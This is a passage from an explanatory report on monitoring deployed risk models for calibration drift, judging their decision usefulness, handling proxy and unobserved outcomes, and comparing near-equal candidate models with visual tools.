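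Most hospitals would find one false alarm per 200 cases too frequent, and a higher limit would delay detection. The simulation also spread its predictions evenly between 0 and 1. Detection takes longer when most predictions are below 10%, because events are rare and each case without one provides little evidence.

The researchers also tested the chart on a model that tells photographs of vehicles from those of animals. They trained the model without any birds or aeroplanes, then monitored it on 3,500 similar images, with the limit set to allow about one false alarm per 100,000 images. The chart stayed below the limit. They then added birds and aeroplanes, which made up half of the remaining images, and the alarm sounded 32 images later. The alarm would have taken much longer if only one image in a hundred had shown a bird or an aeroplane.

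Whether a chart detects a change depends on which error the user sets it to look for. Charts set to detect events becoming more common, or predictions becoming too extreme, found the change in the photographs, but charts set for the opposite errors did not. Someone who does not know what kind of drift to expect should run several charts, though each one adds false alarms. The method also assumes that outcomes are independent of one another given the predictions, and an epidemic or a recession can violate that assumption.

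### Monitors that allow continuous checking

A CUSUM chart will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. An anytime-valid monitor limits the chance of ever raising one, however often someone checks it.

The monitor tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets repeatedly that the model has changed. If the model has not changed, the odds are fair and the gambler's money does not grow on average. The chance of ever turning $1 into $20 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20, by a theorem known as Ville's inequality. A monitor that sounds an alarm when the money reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

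*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses this idea to build PITMonitor, which calculates where each outcome fell within the model's forecast range. An outcome higher than 90% of the range gets a value of 0.9. The monitor then ranks this value among all earlier ones. As long as calibration stays the same, every rank is equally likely, so bets on particular ranks make no money on average. After calibration changes, some ranks become more common and the bets start to make money.

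Since nobody knows when a change will begin, the monitor divides its $1 among all possible starting points. Its total after case t is

Mₜ = eₜ × ( Mₜ₋₁ + 1 / (t(t + 1)) )

Here eₜ is the payout per dollar on the latest bet, and the fraction is the money reserved for a change that begins at case t.

Farran tested the monitor on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. The monitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of them. On average, it took 77 cases to detect a sudden change and 189 to detect a gradual one. When the change began in a small part of the data and spread, detection took 1,919 cases. An older method called ADWIN, which compares recent errors with earlier ones, was faster in all three tests (27, 27 and 115 cases). It raised false alarms in only 0.9% of streams, but that rate is not guaranteed over longer periods. Page-Hinkley, a form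 of cumulative sum (CUSUM), raised a false alarm in 99.6% of streams with the software's default settings, so anyone using a CUSUM method has to set its control limit for their own data.

PITMonitor detects any change in calibration, including an improvement, but not miscalibration that has been constant since the first day, so it should follow an ordinary audit, not replace one. It also assumes that cases do not vary systematically while the model is stable, so seasonal patterns could cause false alarms. Changes are harder to detect after a long stable period. Farran's tests used forecasts of a quantity, such as a temperature, rather than yes-or-no events, so detection delays may differ for a hospital's risk model.

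Xu designed an anytime-valid test that separates a change in the overall level of risk from a change in the slope, and applied it to mortgage prepayment, which rises sharply when interest rates fall and borrowers refinance. The test depends only on which borrowers prepay in a month, not on how many. Suppose one borrower has a predicted probability of 20% and another 50%. If exactly one of them prepays, the chance that it is the second is 80%. If lower interest rates double both borrowers' odds, that chance is still 80%. A refinancing wave therefore cannot trigger the slope test, and a separate monitor tracks the level.

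Xu applied both to Freddie Mac mortgages from January 2016 to August 2025, using one model that was never updated and one retrained every January. The level alarm sounded for both models in January 2018, so yearly retraining did not prevent this kind of drift. Neither model's slope fell detectably below the limit Xu had set in advance.

The protection against false alarms made detection slow. In simulations with 4,000 loans a month, a version of the slope test took a median of 45 months to detect a fall in the slope from 1 to 0.55. A CUSUM chart took 16 months, but it also raised an alarm in 81% of simulations in which the level changed by a large amount and the slope stayed the same.

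### Updating a grouped test case by case

Ebrahim's grouped calibration test is simpler. The auditor divides the range of predictions into ten groups before monitoring starts. For each group, the software stores the number of cases, the observed events, the expected events and the variance expected by chance. Each new patient changes only one group's totals, so the software can recalculate the test in milliseconds without rereading earlier records.

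In a simulation, the test detected a calibration slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients. For a calibrated model, the false alarm rate was about 5% even after 100,000 patients, provided the auditor tested only once. Testing up to ten times and acting on the first alarm raised the rate to 21%. Using a 0.5% significance level for each of ten planned tests reduced it to 3%.

Because the totals cover the whole time since deployment, they can hide recent drift. If predictions are accurate for 24 months and then ten percentage points too high for a month, the average error over the 25 months is only 0.4 points. Ebrahim therefore recommends restarting the totals every month or quarter. Each period then has to contain enough events for a useful test, and the test still can't be run until the outcomes are known.

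### Signals that need no outcomes

A hospital can track some warning signs on the day of the prediction, including the share of missing inputs, the delay before data arrive, and the distribution of predicted probabilities. In Kopanitsa's study, missing and late inputs increased before or alongside the loss of calibration. These signals are easy to act on because a technician can often find and repair a faulty data feed.

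Banks often use the population stability index, which measures how far the distribution of scores or inputs has moved from an earlier period. A value above 0.2 usually counts as a significant shift, but such a shift may be harmless. If a hospital starts to admit younger patients, its predicted risks will fall, and the lower predictions may be correct. In Xu's simulations, the index raised an alarm in every run in which the calibration slope had stayed within its limit.

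The more serious problem is drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Suppose a new drug halves the death rate for a disease, and the same kinds of patients keep arriving with the same test results. The model will predict the same risks of death as before, and they will all be too high. Because the inputs haven't changed, no calculation based on them alone can detect the problem, as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains. Solozobov confirmed this with about 590,000 card transactions. The monitor detected every artificial change that affected the inputs and none that affected only their relationship with fraud. Fraudsters have a reason to cause this kind of drift, since they try to make their transactions look legitimate.

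Another method estimates a model's performance from its own predicted probabilities. If a fraud model flags 100 transactions with an average fraud probability of 80%, the method estimates that 80 of the flags are correct. The estimate is still 80 if only 60 are correct. The method assumes that the model is calibrated, so it cannot check calibration. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that estimating a loss of performance without outcomes requires further assumptions about what has changed.

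A compromise is to obtain a few outcomes early. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that estimates how performance changes as the inputs shift gradually, and requests a small number of outcomes when the estimate becomes too uncertain. This suits tasks where an expert can supply the answer on request, such as reading a scan, but not tasks where the outcome takes years to observe, such as predicting rearrest within three years.

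### What to do after an alarm

When a model loses calibration, Franck and colleagues advise finding out why before recalibrating on recent cases, although recalibrating immediately would be quicker. The supplier may have updated the model, or new kinds of cases may have appeared. If a laboratory feed has failed, recalibration would adjust the probabilities to the faulty data, and they would be wrong again once someone repaired the feed. Checking the inputs takes little effort and does not require outcome data.

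If the data are sound, the pattern of errors helps with the choice between recalibrating and retraining. Shoeibi and colleagues trained a new model on recent loans and compared it with the old one on the same cases. If the new model ranks people much better, the relationship between their characteristics and the outcome has probably changed. Their rules lead to these responses:

| Finding | Suggested response |
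|---|---|
| Ranking is stable and a new model does little better | Continue monitoring |
| Calibration is poor, but changing the intercept repairs most of the error | Test a recalibration before considering retraining |
| Ranking is stable, but a new model does much better | Recalibrate and investigate what changed |
| Calibration is still poor after the correction, and a new model does much better | Retrain or escalate |

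For the LendingClub loans, the new models' AUROC was at most 0.016 higher, so the evidence favoured recalibration. The researchers have not tested whether following these rules leads to better decisions. Their checks could also miss moderate changes. When they artificially altered some outcomes, the comparison responded clearly only to the largest change, which affected 9% of outcomes, and only for some types of model.

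Recalibration also takes time, because only cases from after the change are useful. Suppose a clinic wants 500 such cases before it recalibrates. If it scores ten patients a day and waits 30 days for each outcome, it will have them 80 days after the change. It has to decide whether to keep using the model until then. Suspending it makes sense if the errors are large enough to change many decisions and staff have a safe alternative, such as assessing every patient themselves. If the ranking is still good, the clinic could instead use the model only to decide whom to see first, and tell staff to ignore the percentages.

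## What can a good calibration result fail to show?

A model could pass every check described so far and still not help the hospital. In the emergency returns example, a model that gives every patient the base rate of 20% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help staff decide which patients to visit first.

### Net benefit at a decision threshold

Van Calster and colleagues warn that good calibration and discrimination do not show that a model should guide decisions, because neither takes account of how much harm each kind of mistake does. For the same reason, no particular AUROC makes a model useful. They recommend also reporting a measure such as net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives according to their harm:

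net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of cases, and t is the decision threshold. The weight of each false positive is t / (1 − t), which is one ninth at a threshold of 10%.

Treating everyone and treating no one are policies that need no model, so a model is worth using only if it does better than both. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) calls the model's margin over the better of these two policies its clinical utility, and describes a model as harmful if this margin is negative at any threshold.

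Suppose the hospital has recalibrated its model perfectly, so that it predicts 8% for 500 patients, 20% for 300 and 50% for 200:

| Threshold | Patients flagged | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of treating everyone | Margin over the better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0 |
| 10% | 500 | 0.122 | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| 30% | 200 | 0.057 | −0.143 | 0.057 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | −1.000 | 0 |

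The model is useless at a threshold of 5%, which might suit a cheap phone call, because it flags everyone, and at 60% because it flags no one. At 30%, using it is worth as much as finding 57 patients in every 1,000 who need a visit, with no wasted visits. The model that predicts 20% for everyone has a margin of zero at every threshold.

Even a model that ranks people very well can offer little benefit over treating everyone. At the 10% threshold, the ovarian tumour model ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving every woman advanced surgery. Nearly half of these women had a malignant tumour, so operating on all of them was a reasonable policy at that threshold.

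*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a simpler way to make these comparisons. A model beats treating no one exactly when the event rate among flagged cases is above the threshold, and it beats treating everyone exactly when the event rate among unflagged cases is below the threshold. An overseer can check both conditions by dividing the number of events by the number of cases in each group.

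The hospital's original model predicted 10%, 30% and 70% for the same three groups. At a threshold of 60%, it flags 200 patients and only 50% of them return, so using it is worse than visiting nobody. At a threshold of 25%, it flags 500 patients and 32% of them return, compared with 8% of the rest, so using it is better than visiting everyone or visiting nobody, despite its poor calibration. Recalibration would still raise its net benefit at this threshold from 0.047 to 0.067.

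Hoessly cautions that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold does not reflect the real harms and benefits of the action. Net benefit also needs an uncertainty interval, like any other measure.

### A calibrated prediction of the wrong outcome

Net benefit and calibration both depend on which event the auditor counts. That event is often a proxy outcome, a recorded quantity that stands in for what people care about. For example, rearrest may stand in for reoffending, or a billing code may stand in for sepsis. Users can be misled even when a model predicts the proxy correctly.

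Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this in a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for a programme offering extra help with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, without using race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. Those above the 55th were referred to their doctor, who considered whether the programme would help them.

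The scores were well calibrated to cost for both racial groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Autor's (2025) lecture slides, *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, reproduce these figures.

But at the same score, Black patients were sicker, with more chronic illnesses, higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year because they received less of it. Possible reasons include difficulty reaching a clinic, distrust of the health system and unequal treatment by doctors. A score that predicted cost accurately therefore understated their need for care.

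To measure the effect, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how far the algorithm was from treating equally ill patients alike, but no health system had tested such a change on its programme.

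The developer had reasons to choose cost, since the programme was partly meant to save money, insurers record costs reliably, and similar algorithms across the industry also predicted cost. However, such programmes mainly prevent sudden deterioration, and they increase some kinds of spending, such as primary care. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models, one each to predict total cost, avoidable cost and illness, and all three performed reasonably well on each outcome. They differed most in predicting total cost. The 3% of patients ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the weakest alternative.

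Changing the predicted outcome also reduced the disparity in a larger sample. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

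An auditor can look for the same problem without seeing inside an algorithm, by taking groups with equal scores and comparing them on a second outcome that is closer to the programme's purpose. The second outcome may also be flawed. For example, people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses, so a count of illnesses can understate how sick they are. The finding is stronger because blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern as the count of illnesses.

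### Outcomes that the prediction changes

Obermeyer and colleagues also had to check whether the programme had improved patients' health. The algorithm's scores determined who got help, so a large improvement would have made the health measures a poor test of the algorithm. They ran several experiments to rule this out.

An alarm is meant to change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of cardiac arrest. Nurses respond to every alarm and halve the risk, so 20 patients have an arrest. On a calibration plot, the model seems to overestimate risk by 20 percentage points, although its estimates were correct and its warnings prevented 20 arrests.

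Recalibration would lead to more arrests. If the hospital lowers these predictions to 20% and nurses respond only to predictions above 30%, nobody will respond to these patients, and 40 will have an arrest. Effective treatment of high-risk patients also lowers the calibration slope, so a monitoring team could mistake the lower slope for drift.

The reverse is harder to notice because the audit result looks good. Suppose a model gives 100 intensive care patients each a 90% risk of death, when only 60 would die with full treatment. Doctors believe the prediction and withdraw treatment, 90 patients die, and the model appears perfectly calibrated. Autor describes a milder version in lending, where people with low credit scores have more trouble getting loans and pay higher interest, which damages their credit further.

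The cleanest remedy is to collect predictions and outcomes for a few months before showing anyone the predictions. This measures the risk under ordinary care, which is usually what staff need to know. After launch, the hospital can record how staff responded to each alarm, but auditing only the untreated patients would be misleading, since staff probably left them untreated because they looked less ill. A stronger design withholds a small, random share of alarms. That is hard to justify for cardiac arrest but may be acceptable for a reminder phone call whose value is uncertain.

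### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and a court never learns whether a defendant jailed until trial would have committed an offence if released, so the calibration plot covers only the people who received a loan or were released.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 applicants a 30% risk of default. A loan officer approves 600 of them, and 180 (30%) default. The other 400 might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the true rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. Neither extreme is likely, but the officer presumably had reasons for refusing those 400. If 45% of them would have defaulted, the rate for all 1,000 is 36%, and the model underestimates risk even though its calibration plot for approved applicants is perfect. If the lender instead refuses everyone above a fixed risk threshold, it observes no outcomes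 for that part of the scale.

Some lenders estimate the missing outcomes with methods known as reject inference. Shoeibi and colleagues mention one that aims to reduce the bias from seeing only selected borrowers, but they did not use it, so their LendingClub results describe people whose loans were granted. Any such method must assume something about the refused applicants, commonly that they would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded characteristics. That assumption fails if the loan officer noticed something missing from the records, such as a forged payslip.

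Lenders can learn whether applicants they would normally refuse repay their loans by approving a small random sample of them. Some of these loans will default, and the lender will lose money on them. Courts can hardly release dangerous defendants at random. But if a court assigns cases to judges randomly, an auditor can study defendants whom a lenient judge released and a stricter one would probably have detained. The auditor still learns nothing about how defendants whom every judge would detain would behave if released.

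### Many forecasts of a few elections

Election forecasters learn every outcome, but elections are rare. FlowingData's *FiveThirtyEight evaluates their forecasts* reported that FiveThirtyEight, a news site that gave probabilities for events in politics and sports, had published evaluations of its own forecasts. One calibration graph from 2019 used hundreds of thousands of election predictions.

In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) object that this number greatly overstates the evidence. The graph includes a new prediction for each race on every date with a forecast. A race with 100 daily forecasts adds 100 predictions but only one result, and all the results came from a few election years. The objection applies equally to the rival forecast that two of these researchers worked on for *The Economist*.

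A forecaster can look well calibrated on a small number of forecasts and still be far off. If a forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 70% chance, anywhere from about five to nine of them could happen without casting doubt on the forecasts. Even a sample that small can be slow to collect, since ten US presidential elections would take 40 years.

Results from individual states add less than they seem to, because polls tend to be wrong in the same direction in many states at once. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) quotes a warning from the 2024 campaign that an ordinary polling error of about three points could give one candidate all seven battleground states. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, express the problem in a formula for the variance of a forecaster's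 measured accuracy:

variance = σ² × (1 − ρ) / (N × T) + σ² × ρ / T

If the correlation between results (right or wrong) for states in the same election is 0.3, then 50 states in ten elections provide as much information as 32 independent results, not 500. Even an unlimited number of states would provide only as much as 33, because the error shared by states in the same election shrinks only with more elections.

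By one set of calculations, a forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone flipping a coin. Telling two good forecasters apart takes far longer. If the favourite's true chance is always 89%, a forecaster who says 89% would need 2,588 years to reliably outscore one who says 85%.

Gelman (2024), in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, replies that these figures are too pessimistic because they count only winners. Forecasters also predict vote shares, and correctly predicting a landslide shows far more skill than a lucky guess. He agrees, however, that past results cannot show which of several reasonable forecasts is best and can rule out only extreme ones, such as the 99% chance that some models gave Hillary Clinton in 2016.

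Vote shares are the better test, but they leave the probability of winning uncertain. In an example from Gelman and colleagues, a candidate needs 51.7% of the vote and is forecast to get 54%. The chance of winning is 87.5% if the forecast's typical error (standard deviation) is two points, but below 80% if it is three. A typical error of two points across ten elections would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.5 points, assuming the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

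A forecaster's record in sport is easier to check because sport produces new results every day, but Grimmer and colleagues doubt that skill there carries over to presidential elections. The same caution applies to any audit with many predictions but few separate events, such as hourly scores for the same patients or loans that all went through one recession. The auditor should report the number of separate events, and can calculate intervals by resampling whole elections or patients instead of single predictions.

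### When a person makes the final decision

An audit of a model's predictions does not cover the doctor or judge who acts on them. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that a calibrated model and a calibrated person are not guaranteed to produce calibrated results together when software combines the model's probability with a single answer from the person.

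Suppose a model gives 200 patients a 40% risk. A doctor can see that 100 of them are frail, with a 60% risk, and that the other 100 are robust, with a 20% risk. Asked whether each patient will have the event, the doctor says yes for 60% of the frail patients and 20% of the robust ones, in line with their risks. The software sees only the 40% and the yes or no. The best it can do is predict 50% after a yes and 33% after a no:

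| | Patients | Combined prediction | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail, doctor says yes | 60 | 50% | 60% |
| Frail, doctor says no | 40 | 33% | 60% |
| Robust, doctor says yes | 20 | 50% | 20% |
| Robust, doctor says no | 80 | 33% | 20% |

The combined predictions are calibrated for the 200 patients as a whole, because the event occurs in 40 of the 80 patients for whom the doctor says yes and 40 of the 120 for whom the doctor says no. But the predictions are wrong for both frail and robust patients, whom the doctor could tell apart, because the doctor's answer conveys too little of what the doctor knows. With a treatment threshold of 40%, 40 frail patients would go untreated despite a 60% risk. If the doctor said yes for every frail patient and no for every robust one, the software could use the answer to identify the group and give the right risk for each.

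In the simulations, the combined predictions had a calibration error of zero for the model's groups. For the person's groups, the error was 9 percentage points when the person and the model had overlapping information and 14 when their information was independent.

Improving a model's calibration doesn't always improve the answers produced by combining its predictions with a person's. Researchers tested a common combination method on photographs that 145 people had classified. The method assumes that the person and the model make independent mistakes, but both had seen the same photographs, so it counted the same evidence twice. The combined answers were most accurate when the model's calibration error was 22 points, and several better-calibrated versions gave worse results. In a test on skin lesions, where a simulated person knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location,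 the best-calibrated model gave the best combined results.

In another arrangement, software assigns each case to either the model or the person. This requires an estimate of where the person does better, and that estimate will be incomplete if the person relies on information the software does not have.

Asking for several independent judgments recovers more of what people know, but takes more of their time. Multicalibrating the model for the groups that the person can distinguish would also help, but Nalisnick and colleagues point out that such a model would already contain most of the person's knowledge, leaving little reason to involve the person. They suggest collecting the extra information only for cases near the boundary between those left to the model and those left to the person.

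Most of these results are mathematical or come from small simulations, and they do not cover the most common arrangement, in which a doctor reads the model's prediction and then decides. A hospital can study that arrangement by recording each prediction, the doctor's final decision and the outcome. If the decisions have not changed the outcomes, the hospital can then compare the net benefit of the doctors' decisions with that of following the model alone.

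## How do model comparison interfaces work?

Once someone has produced a set of candidate models, a model comparison interface displays how they differ. A hospital choosing between two models, for example, can use it to see which patients each model gets wrong, which their net benefit does not show.

### Producing the candidates

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software produces candidate models by trying many learning methods and settings on the same data. *A User-based Visual Analytics Workflow for Exploratory Model Analysis* (Cashman, Humayoun and colleagues, 2018) describes an interface built around such a search. The software suggests outcomes that the data might predict, and the user picks one. The software then trains candidate models and shows their predictions on cases held back from training, and the user exports the models they prefer. Most AutoML software skips this comparison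 and returns the model with the best score.

A single model can also supply several candidates, each with a different decision threshold. In the example of emergency returns, the recalibrated model flags 500 patients at a threshold of 10%, including 160 of the 200 who return. At 30% it flags 200 patients, including 100 who return. The lower threshold finds 60 more of the patients who return but requires 300 more visits. Changing the threshold requires no retraining, but all these candidates rank patients in the same order.

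To get candidates that rank people differently, developers can train a model repeatedly while changing the balance between two goals. *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space* does this with 200 decision trees that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Each tree is built to maximise

(1 − θ) × AUROC + θ × parity

Parity is higher when people of different races, genders and ages get more similar predictions, and θ runs from 0 (only AUROC counts) to 1 (only parity counts). The interface sorts the trees into five groups, with these averages:

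| Trees in the group | AUROC | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0.549 | 0.96 |
| 36 | 0.765 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 0.889 | 0.46 |
| 15 | 0.894 | 0.34 |
| 54 | 0.896 | 0.20 |

Starting from the most accurate group, a viewer can raise parity from 0.20 to 0.46 while lowering AUROC by only 0.007. Raising parity further to 0.80 lowers AUROC by another 0.124.

A candidate is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. An interface can hide candidates that aren't Pareto-optimal, because nobody has a reason to prefer them on the chosen criteria. But a Pareto-optimal model can still be useless. The trees with the highest parity achieve it by making nearly the same prediction for everyone, so they barely distinguish high earners from low earners.

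### Equally accurate models that disagree

Many candidate models are often almost equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A Rashomon set contains all the models whose performance is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 people and two yes-or-no characteristics. Each combination of characteristics applies to 25 people, and the event being predicted happens only to people who have exactly one of the two. A linear model, which adds up points for each characteristic, can be right about at most three of the four combinations. Four linear models therefore tie at 75% accuracy, each wrong about a different combination. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and every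 person gets a wrong prediction from one of the four.

They propose two measures of such disagreement. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if a single competing model replaced the current one (50% in the example). Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one competing model (100% in the example).

On records of American defendants from the COMPAS dispute, the most accurate linear model was wrong about a third of the time. Among models at most one percentage point less accurate, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%. To calculate ambiguity, the researchers searched for the most accurate linear model that would reverse the prediction for each defendant, one defendant at a time. Ambiguity is the share of defendants for whom this model was within the one-point limit. In a second dataset, on rearrest for violent crime, the choice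 of model could change the prediction for 73% of Black defendants and 37% of white defendants.

The more accurate two models are, the less often they can disagree on yes-or-no decisions. They can give a person different decisions only if one of them is wrong, so the share of differing decisions cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. But models that make identical decisions can still assign very different probabilities. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two models agree on every yes-or-no decision, yet one gives a person a 9.3% risk and the other gives the same person 40.0%. A hospital's choice between such models would therefore matter to a doctor who tells patients their risk.

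An exhaustive search for competing models is impractical for complicated types of model. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers instead retrain the model several times with small changes, keep the versions with similar accuracy, and measure how much these versions disagree about each person. The researchers recommend giving the results to the organisation that uses the model, so that its staff know which predictions depend on an arbitrary choice of model.

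### Comparing scores and errors

The least detailed display is a table with one row per model and one column per measure. It helps users quickly rule out poor models but not choose between close ones. *Visualizing the Implicit Model Selection Tradeoff* (He and Shaposhnik, 2023) compares credit risk models, five of which tied at 74% accuracy. A grid of how often each pair made the same prediction showed that some models were nearly interchangeable, such as a logistic regression and a neural network that agreed on 98% of cases, while other pairs agreed less often.

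Counting errors in pairs shows more. Suppose a hospital tests models A and B on the same 1,000 patients:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 805 | 45 |
| A wrong | 60 | 90 |

A is wrong about 150 patients and B about 135, so their accuracies are 85.0% and 86.5%. The 895 patients about whom both are right or both are wrong cannot help to separate the models. The evidence comes from the other 105. If the models were equally accurate, A would be the one in error for about half of these. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even:

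z = (60 − 45) / √(60 + 45) = 1.46

A gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven, so the hospital cannot conclude that B is more accurate. If the percentages stayed the same, the hospital would need about 1,800 patients for the gap to pass the usual 5% test. The choice still matters, because 105 patients would get a different decision.

The kind of error also matters. Suppose A's 60 separate errors are 50 false positives and 10 false negatives, and B's 45 are 5 false positives and 40 false negatives. Choosing A means 45 more unnecessary visits and 30 fewer missed patients. A is the better choice if missing a patient does more than 1.5 times as much harm as an unnecessary visit, even though B is more accurate.

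Drawing both models' calibration plots on the same axes shows which model's probabilities are closer to the observed frequencies, and at which levels of risk. Such a plot would have shown that NICE Framingham overestimated cardiovascular risk and QRISK2-2011 did not, a difference not visible in their AUROCs. But the two models may assign a 30% risk to different patients, so comparing the curves at 30% doesn't show how the models' predictions differ for the same patient.

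### Finding the cases behind a disagreement

Manifold, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) developed with machine learning researchers and engineers at Uber, displays individual cases in a grid of scatterplots. Each row of the grid compares two models, and each column represents one possible answer. Every dot is a case. Its horizontal position shows whether the first model chose that answer and how confidently, and its vertical position shows the same for the second model. Cases on which the models agree therefore fall in the top right and bottom left quarters, and disagreements fall in the other two. A dot is blue if the column's answer is correct for that case and red if it is not.

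The user draws a loop around a suspicious cluster of dots, and a second view compares the inputs of those cases with typical inputs for each answer. In one demonstration, a data scientist compared 12 models that identify which of three horror writers wrote a passage. She selected passages that a neural network, but not a simpler model, had confidently but wrongly attributed to H. P. Lovecraft. The most frequent word in them was "old", which is also common in Lovecraft's stories. This suggested giving the word less weight, but she would have to retrain the network to find out whether the word had caused the errors.

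Narkar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) adapted these scatterplots for *Model LineUpper*, an interface for data scientists who use AutoML. It combines them with a table of scores and panels showing how much each input matters to each model. In their example, IBM's software made 16 models of loan applications by applying four levels of optimisation to each of four learning methods. When the user draws a box around some dots, those applications stay coloured in every scatterplot, and the panels change to show which inputs mattered for them. In one selection, a gradient-boosted model (a combination of many small decision trees) was right about many applications that a logistic regression got wrong. The size of their monthly instalments counted towards predicting a good loan in the boosted model but had little weight in the other models.

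Manifold and Model LineUpper both display predicted probabilities, but neither includes a calibration plot among its main views. A dense line of dots near the end of an axis shows that a model is confident, but not whether that confidence is justified.

He, Raj and colleagues (2024) designed *VMS* for people who want to use a model but do not build models. Of 16 earlier comparison tools they reviewed, 12 were for developers. Their example compares four models that predict how many hours a patient will stay in intensive care. The user first sees a bar chart of each model's error, with 95% intervals, and a grid showing how far apart each pair's predictions are. Clicking a pair opens scatterplots of the two models' predictions and errors for each patient.

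Another panel in VMS shows all 336 inputs at once, as 14 measurements (such as heart rate) over 24 hours. The colour of each cell shows whether the value is above or below average, and two bars show how much each model relied on that value. The user can also filter patients by age, type of unit and other characteristics. In one scenario, a user looks at heart patients aged 66 to 70 and prefers the model that relies more on blood pressure to the one that relies heavily on measures of consciousness. That reason is medically sensible, but the filter leaves only five patients, so the models' error rates in this group are weak evidence for either one.

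Scatterplots become unwieldy with many models, because each plot compares two models and ten models form 45 pairs. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (Panavas, Crnovrsanin and colleagues, 2025) describes SetMLVis, a tool that uses bars instead. It is for practitioners who compare models that find objects in photographs. Each bar shows the number of detections made by one combination of models, and filled circles beside the models' names identify the combination. In the hospital example, the same kind of chart would show three bars for errors: 60 for A alone, 45 for B alone and 90 for both. With a third model, there could be up to seven bars.

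Clicking a bar in SetMLVis opens the photographs behind it. In one example, two models often agreed on wrong detections, and the photographs showed that both had marked only a dog's head instead of the whole dog. The user sets how much two marked areas must overlap to count as the same detection, and requiring more overlap makes the models appear to disagree more.

*Learning-From-Disagreement* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), from the payment company Visa, automates part of the search for differences between two models. It collects the cases that only one of the models flags, then trains a third model to predict which of the two flagged each case. The inputs that the third model relies on show where the original models differ. For example, it might show that one of two spam filters catches more of the spam that contains many links. Users can choose which inputs to give the third model,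 which helps when a supplier has not disclosed what its own model uses.

### Tools for exploring many near-equal models

More recent tools display whole Rashomon sets. *VAR* (Jin, 2025) describes an interface for model developers that shows 152 decision trees with similar overall performance. Each dot represents a model rather than a case. Its position depends on two features that the developer selects, and its colour shows a measure of performance. Developers can use the interface to find trees that still work well when certain inputs are missing, which an overall accuracy score may not show.

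*Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARSA ML, which analyses the candidate models from AutoML software. The user sets a tolerance, and a dashboard lists the models within it and shows how much their predictions differ. For each person, it can calculate the viable prediction range, which runs from the lowest to the highest probability these models give. A range from 28% to 33% means the choice of model hardly matters for that person, while a range from 10% to 60% means it could decide the outcome. Another page shows which models do well on two measures at once and highlights the Pareto-optimal ones.

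The researchers used it to compare two AutoML programs, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. AutoGluon produced more near-equal models, but H2O's models disagreed more, both in their predictions and about which inputs mattered. Some of the disagreement about inputs may come from how the researchers measured importance. They used one method for all AutoGluon models, but a different method for H2O's neural networks than for its other models. Model LineUpper has a similar weakness, because it calculates overall importance differently for regression models and tree-based models before putting the results on a common scale.

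### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison should test both models on the same cases, and those cases should not be in either model's training data. If the hospital had tested A and B on two separate groups of 1,000 patients, the same gap of 1.5 percentage points would have a z of only 0.96, because one group might have been easier to predict.

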